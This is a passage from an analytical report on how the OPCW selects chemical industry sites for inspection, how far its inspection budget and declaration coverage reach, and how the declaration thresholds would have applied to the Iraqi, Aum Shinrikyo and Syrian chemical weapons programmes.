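The treaty also limits each site to two inspections a year. The yearly maximum for a country is three plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared for Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, up to a total of 20. Inspections of both kinds of site count towards this maximum.

A country with 20 sites can receive up to four inspections a year, and a country with 100 can receive up to eight. The maximum reaches 20 at 340 sites and goes no higher, so in a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors can visit at most 2% of them a year.

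A few countries have most of the uninspected sites. For the 2022 inspections, four countries had between 50 and 350 sites in each of pools A, B and C. A country with 350 in each would have 1,050 uninspected sites. At 20 inspections a year, visiting them all would take more than 50 years, even if no inspections went to Schedule 3 sites or repeat visits.

If the draw picks more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat gives the extra inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2015) found that this moved some inspections to sites with lower scores. The cap also weakens the link between the size of a country's industry and the number of inspections the country receives. In the 2022 draw, the correlation between the two was 0.98 before the Secretariat applied the cap and 0.89 after.

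Asia had 59% of the sites open to inspection but only 51% of the inspections planned for 2022. The gap was wider in 2014, when Asia had 58% of the sites and 41% of the inspections. Western Europe and the countries grouped with it had 31% of the sites and 32% of the inspections planned for 2022. Eastern Europe and Latin America each had 8% of the planned inspections but no more than 5% of the sites.

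### What the yearly reviews found

The OPCW began publishing yearly reviews of the method in 2013. In these reviews, a site counts as highly relevant if its A15 score is at least 100. The Secretariat's simulations in 2011 predicted that these sites would receive 54% of inspections. They received 50% in the first year, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2013). Under the 2007 method, sites with an A14 score of at least 100 received about a third, although the two scores are not directly comparable.

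The table gives the results for several years. The figures for 2021 and 2022 cover the 162 sites the Secretariat selected for each year, because the pandemic prevented most of the planned visits in 2021 and reduced the budget for 2022.

| Inspection year | Highly relevant sites as a share of all sites | Their share of inspections | Countries selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not given | 50% | 39 |
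| 2014 | 17% | 47% | 47 |
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 37 |
| 2021 (plan) | 22% | 37% | 40 |
| 2022 (plan) | 22% | 40% | 41 |

In 2014 the highly relevant sites received almost three times as many inspections as they would have in a plain lottery, but by 2022 they received less than twice as many. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) suggests that fewer high-scoring sites were left to select, because each year's inspections removed some from the uninspected pools. An increase in repeat visits is a less likely explanation, because the Secretariat had already raised their share of inspections from 5% in 2011 to 20% by 2014, when the targeting was still strong.

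The reviews also show that the A15 score has little effect within each pool. In the 2022 selection, sites that scored less than 10 made up 14% of pool A but 25% of the sites selected from it. Highly relevant sites made up 37% of the pool and 42% of the selection, and those in between made up 49% of the pool and 33% of the selection. Low-scoring sites may have been selected so often because many of them are in countries with few sites in the pool, where the formula's square roots give each site a large share of the points.

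Most of the targeting therefore comes from the fixed 85–10–5 split between the pools. A site's score matters mainly because it determines whether the site ranks in the top third in its country, and the size of the score has much less influence after that.

In 2020 the OPCW concluded that the method only "partially" achieved its goals and recommended adjusting the probability calculation to favour the most relevant sites within each pool. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) and the 2023 review again found that the score had little effect within the pools, but both concluded that the method achieved its goals and dropped the recommendation. This more favourable conclusion is defensible if the goal is only to do better than a lottery, but the problem the OPCW had wanted to fix in 2020 remained.

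### Geographical balance and relevance

The Secretariat also has to meet a target for geographical spread. In October 2011 the Executive Council approved guidelines under which at least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the countries with sites open to inspection should receive at least one industry inspection a year. Any kind of industry inspection counts, including those for listed chemicals. Under the guidelines, no country should go more than about eight years between inspections.

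The number of countries that received inspections of sites making unlisted chemicals fell steadily from 2016 to 2019. Some governments complained that inspectors were returning to the same sites too often. In 2019 the Secretariat adjusted the method to make recently inspected sites less likely to be selected again soon. The number of countries in the plan rose to 46 for 2020, and the average gap between visits to the same site grew. But the OPCW had warned that the wider spread probably would not last, and the number fell to 40 in the plan for 2021.

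The 2019 adjustment improved geographical balance more than relevance. Counting all industry inspections, the Secretariat reached 52% of eligible countries in 2019 and planned to reach 56% in 2021 and 53% in 2022. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). If the number of countries with sites open to inspection stayed at its end-2024 level of 80, the share for 2025 was about 49%, just below the minimum.

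Sengupta and Hassan offer a mathematical argument for giving small countries extra weight. They asked which formula for country points would maximise the expected number of countries where inspectors find at least one violation, rather than the expected number of violations. Once inspectors find one violation in a country, other governments have grounds to demand closer inspection there, so finding a second may add less than finding a first one in another country.

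Researchers compared the OPCW's formula with the best possible one, using declarations from 77 countries at the end of 2006. They tested six cases, combining two yearly numbers of inspections with three assumptions about how often an inspection finds a violation. In all six, the OPCW's formula came within 2% of the best result and did better than both methods the Secretariat had used before 2008. The best formula gave countries extra weight for additional sites only up to about 340, where the treaty's cap stops rising.

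This is a good defence of the square root in the country points, but it assumes that an inspection is equally likely to find a violation at any site in any country. If that were true, the A15 score would be pointless. If a multipurpose pesticide site is much more likely than a urea plant to hide a weapons programme, a formula that sends more inspectors to pesticide sites could find violations in more countries. Nobody can estimate the difference from past results, because the 521 inspections of these sites between April 2000 and December 2007 found no violations.

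There is also a political argument for geographical balance. A country with one low-scoring site might otherwise go decades without an inspection, and a country with a large chemical industry might resent receiving nearly all of them. But a visit to a urea plant is unlikely to reveal much about chemical weapons, and it uses an inspection that could have gone to a more relevant site.

The treaty's cap limits how much a formula based purely on relevance could achieve. In the imaginary pool with Countries X and Y, a draw based only on A15 scores would make each site in Country Y 11 times as likely to be selected as the site in Country X. Nearly all the selections would be in Country Y, but inspectors could visit only 20 sites there in a year, so the remaining inspections would have to go elsewhere. The Secretariat could still give the score more weight when choosing among sites in the same country,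 without changing how many inspections each country receives.

### When the uninspected sites run out

By 2022 about three-quarters of the countries with sites open to inspection had few or no uninspected sites left, and the OPCW expected another 15 countries to reach that point within a few years. Four or five countries would then have most of the sites in pools A, B and C. Each country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, so five countries could receive at most 100. The OPCW carried out 130 inspections of these sites in 2025. If it kept up that number, at least 30 would have to take place in other countries, mostly as repeat visits to sites in pool D.

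Pool D will therefore become more important for geographical balance, but the Secretariat does not divide it by score the way it divides the uninspected sites. It uses the same points formula as in the other pools, which gives sites in small countries a large advantage. The A factor lowers a recently inspected site's score, but this only partly reduces its chance of being selected again.

In consultations in 2024, governments discussed how the selection method had performed. They also discussed highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, which include potent drugs made in amounts too small to reach the declaration threshold. The Director-General announced no change to the method in the March 2026 statement.

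The only information the A15 formula uses from an earlier inspection is its date, but the treaty lets the Secretariat use all the information it has about a site's characteristics and activities. For sites in pool D that have already been inspected under Part IX, this includes the inspectors' reports. If inspectors also rated how easily a plant could switch to making a chemical weapon, as they do at the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site, the Secretariat could use those ratings to decide where to return. This possible improvement would not require governments to declare anything more.

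## How much of the chemical industry is declared and inspected

When governments adopt the OPCW's budget, they decide how many inspections it will carry out. The selection formula only distributes those inspections among sites. In 2024 the Technical Secretariat carried out 200 inspections at industrial sites. At the end of that year, 5,072 sites were open to routine inspection.

A weapons programme at a civilian plant could go unnoticed if the government never declares the plant, if inspectors never visit it, or if they visit and see nothing wrong. The OPCW publishes detailed figures on inspections, less complete figures on declarations, and very little that would help estimate how often an inspection would detect a breach.

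### Do inspectors reach the declared plants?

The first four columns of figures below come from the OPCW's report on 2024, and the rest are calculated from them. "Years for one round" is the time inspectors would need to visit every inspectable site at the 2024 rate, with no repeat visits.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Share inspected | Years for one round |
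|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 229 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 755 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 98 | 2.7% | 37 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals (OCPFs) | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 1,141 | 3.1% | 32 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 2,223 | 3.9% | 25 |

Each total is the sum of the four rows, so a large site that makes both listed and unlisted chemicals is probably counted more than once.

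Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites make up 5% of the inspectable sites but took 44% of the inspector-days, which fits the treaty's ranking of chemicals by risk. Schedule 3 sites fit it less well, since inspectors visited them slightly less often than sites that make no listed chemical. A few more Schedule 3 visits would close the gap. Inspectors may also visit some Schedule 3 sites for their unlisted products, but those visits are mostly to other plants.

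Outside Schedule 2, the inspection thresholds exempt very few declared sites. Only 26 of the 400 declared Schedule 3 sites were not open to inspection, so few declared sites fall between the 30-tonne threshold for declaration and the 200-tonne threshold for inspection. The number of plants that make less than 30 tonnes is unknown because nobody has to declare them.

Of the sites declared for unlisted chemicals, 176 were not open to inspection. These sites were declared only because of the special rule for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine compounds, so that rule adds only about 4% to the list of declared sites.

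If governments abolished the inspection thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, they would add 202 sites to the 4,815 already eligible. The number of inspections would not change unless they also raised the budget.

### The odds for a single plant

The 32 years in the table describe an orderly round in which inspectors never return to a site before they have seen all the others. The Secretariat draws sites at random, so some would wait much longer. Suppose every OCPF has the same chance of a visit each year, 137 in 4,441. The chance that a given site receives no visit in ten years is then

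(1 − 137/4,441)^10 ≈ 0.73

or 73%. After 32 years, the time an orderly round would take, more than a third of the sites would still be waiting.

The actual draw is weighted towards high-scoring sites and small countries. In a country with 1,000 sites, where the cap allows 20 inspections a year, sites have on average at least an 82% chance of going ten years without an inspection.

A government that planned to misuse a plant for only a short time would have a much better chance of avoiding inspection. An average "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) has about a 6% chance of being visited over two years, and the inspectors would give five days' notice.

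To visit each OCPF once every ten years, the Secretariat would need to carry out about 444 inspections a year instead of 137. An OCPF inspection took 8.3 inspector-days on average in 2024, so the additional visits would take about 2,560 inspector-days, more than the OPCW used for all industry inspections that year. The yearly cap on inspections would also make this schedule impossible in a country with more than 60 sites.

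### The inspection budget

| Year | Industry inspections |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year |
| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 approved |
| 2027 | 241 approved, with preliminary funding |

The pandemic explains the collapse in inspections in 2020 and 2021, but not why the number then levelled off at 200 a year. By 2024 inspectors could travel again, and they carried out exactly as many inspections as the budget provided for. If the OPCW had kept to 241 inspections a year from 2020 to 2025, it would have carried out 528 more than it did, or more than two years' worth at the old rate.

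The reduction made a moderate difference to an individual plant's chance of inspection. In 2015, when the budget was at its highest, the plan allocated 169 visits among 4,278 OCPFs. At that rate, a plant had a 67% chance of going ten years without a visit, compared with 73% at the 2024 rate.

Industry inspections did not rise after July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile, even though checking that destruction had been the inspectors' other main job. UNIDIR (2026) counts 3,518 weapons-related inspections between 1997 and August 2025. In 2024 there were only 29, compared with 200 in industry. But non-routine missions, such as investigations of alleged use, took another 820 inspector-days, about as many as 98 OCPF visits would have needed. Inspectors cannot always switch between these jobs, but funding for both is under the same pressure.

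The OPCW also tries to fit more inspections into each trip. In 2024 it ran 54 "sequential" missions, in which a team goes from one inspection to the next without returning to The Hague. Twelve of them crossed a border. Before the pandemic it carried out 241 inspections and ran 54 to 60 sequential missions each year, so these missions have become somewhat more common relative to the number of inspections.

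In November 2025 the Conference of the States Parties approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and a return to the old number, 241, for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The verification budget was to rise by about 3%, from €33.2 million to €34.2 million, while the number of industry inspections rose by 15%. Even if the whole increase had gone to the 31 additional inspections, it would have provided only about €31,000 for each. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the return to 241 and called for adequate resources for verification in later years.

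According to the decision's footnotes, the 2027 money was only preliminary, and governments were to review the organisation's finances again in 2026 before confirming it. At the time of the vote, 32 States Parties were already behind with their contributions.

On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Most of the shortfall came from the United States, the largest contributor, which had not paid its full share for 2026. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) put the unpaid amount at about €20 million. It also quoted Dallafior as saying that every unit of the Secretariat had orders to suspend operational activities from 1 December, take stock and revise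 its plans for 2027.

The OPCW's reserve for late payments, the Working Capital Fund, has a target of only €8 million to €9 million, less than half the gap. A late payment may not restore the lost work, because money that arrives after the end of the year often comes too late for that year's programme. Governments then have to decide what else to do with the money.

The planned return to 241 inspections in 2027 is therefore in doubt. The number of inspections can fall within weeks if one large contributor does not pay, whereas changing a threshold requires a treaty procedure.

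### Do governments declare the right plants?

Eighty of the 193 States Parties have declared at least one industrial site, and all 80 have at least one site open to inspection. The other 113 have declared none. Many of them are small or have little chemical industry, so they may well have nothing to declare, but the OPCW has few ways to tell whether a state has no sites to declare or has neglected to declare them.

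In 2024, 102 countries sent in annual reports on their past activities, and 26 of them, about a quarter, missed the deadline. A report that arrives a few weeks late can still be complete. The main harm is to planning, since the Secretariat needs current data before it selects sites.

It is harder to tell which countries should have reported but did not. The reports for 2023 linked 124 States Parties to trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 countries reported. At least 22 therefore appear in the data only because a trading partner named them. Some may have imported too little to have anything to declare, and others may not have collected the figures. One State Party had still not made the initial declaration that the treaty requires when a country joins.

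Weak national laws are a likely cause of such gaps. The OPCW counted 65 States Parties in 2024 that did not legally require companies to report Schedule 3 production. If a company in one of these states has a declarable plant but ignores a request for figures, the government may honestly report that it knows of no such plant.

The records are much better for sites already on the list. In 2024, 77 of the 80 countries with declarable OCPFs (about 96%) updated their lists at least partly. The updates covered 99.5% of the declared sites, so the other three countries had only about 23 sites between them. These figures don't cover plants that governments never declared.

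Inspections correct only some of the errors. Three of the OCPFs that inspectors visited in 2024, or 2.2%, turned out not to be subject to inspection. At that rate, nearly 100 of all 4,441 sites would be on the list by mistake, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Inspectors can find these errors because they visit sites on the list, but they are never sent to plants that are wrongly missing from it. The number of errors found on site therefore can't be used to estimate how many plants are missing.

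By one official count, the United States alone has about 12,000 chemical plants, more than twice the number of sites that all the States Parties together have declared. Most of the industry therefore appears to be undeclared.

Most of the missing plants are probably missing for good reasons. Broad counts of chemical plants can include businesses that mix paint, bottle cleaning products or separate gases from air, which do not synthesise organic chemicals. Plants that make only hydrocarbons, explosives or unlisted inorganic chemicals such as chlorine are exempt too. In addition, the American figure counts plants, while the treaty counts whole sites. A fair comparison would need the number of sites that synthesise relevant chemicals, including those below the thresholds, but the 12,000 figure does not separate these from the rest.

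Coverage also looks very different when measured by tonnage instead of by number of sites. Suppose a country has ten sites that each make 10,000 tonnes of organic chemicals a year and 90 that each make 100 tonnes, and none of the products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Only the ten large sites have to be declared. They are 10% of the sites but make 92% of the output. The 92% figure is more relevant if the concern is army-sized stockpiles. If the concern is a few hundred kilograms of nerve agent, the 10% figure is more relevant, because each small site operates at a large enough scale to make that much if it has suitable equipment.

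The published figures can show that governments mostly report on time and keep their lists current, but not whether those lists include the plants that would be most useful to a weapons programme. To find out, someone would have to identify the plants with suitable equipment from a national register of chemical companies and check how many of them the government had declared. A government with a good register could do this without naming any firm.

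### Would a visit reveal a breach?

Inspectors carried out 200 inspections in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for questions about compliance that an inspection leaves unresolved. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200, inspectors recommended that the government concerned supply further information in its declarations.

The OPCW does not break down the last figure, so the omissions could range from minor to significant. A missing product code matters little, but an uncounted plant could change a site's relevance score and its chance of being selected for inspection. Still, the figure suggests that routine inspections help improve declarations, since inspectors often find something to add even though companies have had years to learn the forms.

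The absence of uncertainties is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the plants were complying with the treaty or that the inspectors could not detect violations. The same problem affects the 521 OCPF inspections between 2000 and 2007, which found no violations. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* produces no positive results, the true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. For 521 inspections, this gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or about 25 of today's 4,441 sites.

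That limit is weaker than it looks, because it treats the inspections as a simple random sample, which they were not, and applies an old result to the present industry. More importantly, it assumes that the inspectors would have recognised every violation. If they would have recognised only one in ten, the limit rises to nearly 6%, or about 250 sites, and a single site could be enough to supply a weapons programme. Nobody seriously suspects as many as 250, but governments base that view mainly on intelligence and general knowledge of each other's industries rather than on the inspection results.

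Chemical samples would give the strongest evidence, since traces of a nerve agent or its breakdown products can remain in equipment after a company has altered its records. But only 55 of the OPCW's 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, about 3%, involved sampling and analysis. If the six sampled inspections a year carried out in 2024 were spread evenly over the 5,072 inspectable sites, each site would be sampled about once every 845 years.

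Inspectors can also find a breach without taking samples. An experienced chemist might notice a reactor that no declared product requires, or an operator who can't explain what a production line is for. Such clues are most useful when a company has been careless. Records and interviews offer much less protection against a government that has prepared the site and coached its staff. The notice period helps such a government, and States Parties held consultations in 2024 on lengthening it.

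The detection rate affects the system's value at least as much as the budget does. Suppose a government runs an illegal programme for ten years at a declared OCPF with an average chance of inspection.

| Share of breaches that a visit would reveal | Chance of discovery in ten years at the 2024 rate | With a fifth more inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 31% |
| 50% | 14% | 17% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% |

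The shares in the first column are assumptions, and the right-hand column corresponds roughly to the return from 200 inspections to 241. The additional inspections improve detection in every row, but detection varies much more between rows than between columns. If inspectors now recognise one breach in ten, training or equipment that raised this to two in ten would improve detection more than restoring the whole pre-pandemic programme.

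A 14% chance of exposure should still worry a government that expects severe consequences if it is caught. It may be enough to deter a government that has other ways to get what it wants, but it is less likely to stop one that believes its survival depends on chemical weapons. Any government can lower the risk further by using a plant it has not declared.

An estimate of the detection rate would be useful before governments argue over the next 40 inspections. The OPCW already runs regular proficiency tests for the laboratories that analyse its samples, and by the end of 2024 it had approved 30 of them for environmental samples. It could test routine inspections in a similar way. A volunteer company would set up a plausible cover story at a real plant, with false records and a harmless stand-in for a listed chemical. Several teams would then inspect the plant under the normal time limits without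 knowing whether anything was wrong. Some plants would need to have no staged violation, so that the teams could not assume there was one. A dozen such trials would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which is currently a guess.

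## Three weapons programmes set against the thresholds

Inspection results cannot show how many breaches inspectors miss, so this section tests the thresholds against three known weapons programmes, whose histories show roughly how much material each used and who would have had to report it. Iraq in the 1980s and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo acted before the Convention took effect in 1997, so their cases can only indicate what today's rules would have caught. Syria joined in 2013 and gave the OPCW a false account of its weapons.

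A plant can be missing from the OPCW's list because it makes less than the threshold and its owner does not have to report it, or because it makes more and someone has failed to report it. A lower threshold adds small plants whose owners follow the rules, but it does not make a government or a sect report a plant it wants to hide.

### Iraq: thousands of tonnes from abroad

According to UNMOVIC (2006), the United Nations commission that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes, Iraq could not make its own precursors for chemical weapons in the early 1980s and bought them abroad. By the end of 1984, Iraq had made hundreds of tonnes of agent and supplied its forces with several thousand filled munitions.

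By April 1994 Iraq had declared 17,657 tonnes of imported precursors and 4,340.5 tonnes of agent, according to a UN report summarised in the chronology CBW Events. Another Iraqi account, in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Chemical Weapons Program Profile*, gives 20,150 tonnes of key precursors made or bought, of which Iraq used 14,500 and had 5,650 left. All these figures come from Iraq, and nobody has fully verified them.

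The quantity of agent Iraq declared is more than 4,300 times the treaty's one-tonne national ceiling and more than four times France's 1,000-tonne figure for a militarily significant quantity. The programme ran from the mid-1970s to at least 1991, so imports averaged about 1,100 tonnes a year and were probably much higher in the war years. Even if Iraq had divided an average year's imports equally among ten chemicals, it would have imported 110 tonnes of each, well above today's trade reporting thresholds of 1 tonne for a Schedule 2 precursor and 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

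Iraq used about 3.3 tonnes of key precursors for every tonne of agent it declared. This figure counts some material twice, because some precursors were used to make others. At that rate, 10 tonnes of precursors, the Schedule 2 inspection threshold, would give about 3 tonnes of agent. Calculations that assume full yield, such as 13 tonnes of mustard agent from 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol, therefore make the thresholds look laxer than they would be for a programme like Iraq's.

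### What trade reports would have shown

Suppose Iraq and its suppliers' home countries had all belonged to the Convention in the 1980s, under today's reporting rules. Iraq would probably have hidden its imports, but the exporting governments had less reason to hide their exports. The Technical Secretariat would then have seen reported exports to Iraq with no matching imports.

Such mismatches are common, but Iraq's would have been unusually large. If all its precursors had been on Schedule 2, its imports in an average year would have equalled about 12% of the world trade declared for that schedule in 2023. If they had all been on Schedule 3, the share would have been only 0.2%, although an official who knew how little of these chemicals Iraqi industry could use might still have noticed the imports.

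The reports would have come late, because governments have until the end of March to report the previous year's trade. A shipment in January 1983 might not have appeared until nearly 15 months later, and Iraq already had its hundreds of tonnes of agent by the end of 1983. The totals also omit the buyer and the use, so the Secretariat could only have asked the two governments to explain the difference, and Iraq could have answered that the chemicals were for pesticides.

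If Iraq had stayed outside the Convention, which it joined only in 2009, the stricter rules for trade with non-members would have barred Schedule 2 sales to it. Schedule 3 sales would have required a certificate of peaceful use, but the government running the weapons programme would have issued it.

Export licensing has the advantage that officials can stop a sale before the chemical leaves. According to UNMOVIC, there were no international controls on dual-use chemicals in the 1970s and early 1980s. Later in the 1980s, individual countries and the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, began to restrict sales. Iraq acknowledged that these measures significantly affected its programme, and UNMOVIC (2005) describes shortages of precursors and equipment.

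Iraq responded in part by making more precursors itself, in plants it built and ran from 1986 to 1990. The gap between its two declared totals suggests that these plants made about 2,500 tonnes, or 500 tonnes a year, though the totals may not cover the same chemicals. That rate is well above the Schedule 2 thresholds, but only Iraq's government could have declared the plants.

Lower thresholds could have exposed small sales to Iraq. A country that exports only 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year does not have to report it. Ten such countries could send Iraq 250 tonnes without reporting a sale, whereas a 1-tonne threshold would require all ten to report. Iraq's large purchases would have exceeded the present thresholds anyway.

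After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN monitored Iraq's imports and exports of dual-use goods much more closely. UNMOVIC (2006) concluded that this gave "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq was not diverting these goods, but UNMOVIC had helped to run the system it was judging. The Security Council had also imposed that system on a defeated country, and few members of the Convention would accept it for their own trade.

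### Aum Shinrikyo: a buyer with nothing to declare

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect, released sarin in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had already tried biological weapons without success. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that its chemical work began in earnest in 1993 and included a sarin test on a remote property it had bought in Western Australia. The sect planned to make sarin by the tonne and bought commodity chemicals in bulk.

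Under the Convention, the sect's sarin would have been illegal in any quantity. A plant that made sarin by the tonne would probably also have made enough Schedule 2 intermediates to pass the 1-tonne threshold, but the sect would not have declared the sarin or the intermediates.

Its purchases are a better test of the rules because they involved companies that had no part in the plot. Suppose a group buys 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 precursor from a manufacturer in its own country. This exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, but the buyer has nothing to declare because the threshold applies only to production. If the manufacturer makes 5,000 tonnes a year, it declares a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes whether or not it sells to the group. The national totals leave out consumption. The OPCW would therefore have no record of the sale, even though the manufacturer had followed every rule.

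Cutting the threshold from 30 tonnes to 1 would make no difference, because the group buys the chemical and produces none of it. If the treaty also counted consumption, as it does for Schedule 2, the group would have to declare its 50 tonnes. It would presumably ignore the rule, but the police could then act on the missing declaration without first proving that anyone was making a weapon.

It would be more useful to make sellers name their customers, as Britain does, because sellers usually have honest businesses to protect. An official who saw a religious group on the list could ask why it wanted 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor. This would work only if somebody read the list, and national officials and police, rather than the OPCW, would be responsible for it.

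The military case for high thresholds is also weakest for Aum. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, discussed new technologies such as AI and recalled the view that the sect had lacked technical means that are now widely available. It still injured thousands of people, and a group better at chemistry could do more harm with much less than a tonne.

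### Syria: weapons missing from the declaration

Syria had to declare all its chemical weapons, whatever the quantity, when it joined the Convention in 2013. It disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. The OPCW certified only what the government had declared, though some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

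The Secretariat soon found gaps in the declaration. By May 2026 it had raised 26 issues and resolved 7, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations by then, but the Secretariat had information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

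Inspectors could investigate these locations properly only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By July 2025 they had visited nine locations, five of them undeclared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 and thought that Syria might have to declare at least four. They had not yet visited most of the suspected locations. The share that Syria has to declare may be different there, because security conditions and intelligence helped determine where the teams went.

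Some of the evidence disappeared before inspectors could reach it. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit until January 2026 for security reasons, the OPCW reported in March. They found 14 large storage containers empty and the cylinders gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders.

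Other visits were more successful. Samples from buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and further samples contained another. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the finds needed careful examination and accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame.

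In June the new Syrian government amended the declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction of Syrian weapons since 2014. They identified more suspected equipment in early November, Ibrahim (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW has said he does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

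These weapons were not left out of the declaration because of an industrial threshold. Assad's government could have hidden the 42 bombs even if the treaty had required companies to report every kilogram of thiodiglycol.

Syrian forces also used chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's lists. The OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. A threshold low enough to cover one cylinder would also cover waterworks and swimming pools that use chlorine.

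### What a lower threshold could have changed

| Activity | Who would have had to report it | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Large exports of precursors to Iraq | Exporting countries and Iraq | None, since they were already far above it |
| Small exports to Iraq | Iraq; exporting countries only if their totals passed the threshold | Exporting countries would report more of them |
| Iraq's own precursor plants | Iraq | None |
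| Aum's purchases of Schedule 3 chemicals within Japan | Nobody, if the sect only bought them | None, unless the rule also covered buyers or sales |
| Aum's sarin | The sect, through the Japanese government | None |
| Syria's hidden munitions | Syria | None, since no minimum applied |
| Syria's use of chlorine | No industry report required | None at any practical level |

Only the small exports clearly support a lower threshold. But these three programmes are poor evidence about small programmes, because they are well known either for their size or because somebody used the weapons. A programme that made a few tonnes a year at a civilian plant, and whose weapons were never used, might have stayed secret, and a lower threshold could matter more in such a case.

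A lower threshold can also help against a government that would never obey it. Suppose an intelligence service discovers an undeclared plant making 25 tonnes of phosgene a year. Under the present rules the plant does not have to be declared, so an accuser would need evidence of a weapons purpose. If the threshold were 10 tonnes, the failure to declare the plant would itself be a breach, which is much easier to prove than a weapons purpose.

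The Secretariat could still not visit an undeclared site on its own initiative. After a reported attack on a chemical site in Karaj, Iran, in June 2025, the Director-General said that the Secretariat had no mandate to verify the site or monitor its data, because it was not a declared facility. Iran was not necessarily required to declare it. Inspectors could visit such a site only if the country invited them or another State Party requested a challenge inspection.

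### Why a false declaration can still be useful

Defenders of declarations can argue that requiring them makes cheating harder even when governments lie. A government that declares nothing only has to keep its programme secret, but one that files a false declaration must also keep its documents, equipment, staff testimony and trading partners' figures consistent with that declaration, and any sample or defector can contradict it.

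Syria's case partly supports this argument. Its declaration led to the destruction of 27 production facilities and gave the Secretariat specific statements to check. The Secretariat concluded that Assad's government had continuously tried and failed to mislead it. When the new government took over, inspectors already had a list of unanswered questions to put to former weapons experts.

But the Secretariat learned that the declaration was false long before it found the missing bombs. Assad's forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the treaty. The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights under the Convention in 2021, but Assad still did not correct the declaration. The Executive Council restored those rights in July 2026, under the new government.

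The argument is also weaker for ordinary industry. Syria had to describe its weapons, agents and production facilities in detail, so investigators had many statements to test. The declaration for a pesticide plant that makes only unlisted chemicals contains so little that the owner could also make several tonnes of nerve agent there without falsifying any of it.

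## Small continuous reactors and what tonnage no longer shows

When negotiators chose the thresholds, a plant that made a tonne or more of a toxic chemical in a year usually needed large vessels, strong ventilation and somewhere to put its waste. Tonnage was always a poor guide to what a plant could make, but it roughly indicated the plant's size and how easily outsiders could find it. Reactors that fit on a laboratory bench have since made tonnage a less reliable guide to both.

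### Batch production and flow production

Most drugs, dyes and pesticides come from batch plants, where workers fill and empty a vessel for each load. In continuous or "flow" production, pumps push raw materials through a tube, and the product comes out of the far end for as long as the pumps run. Oil refineries and fertiliser works have operated this way for generations, but small-scale flow equipment for making complicated organic chemicals is more recent.

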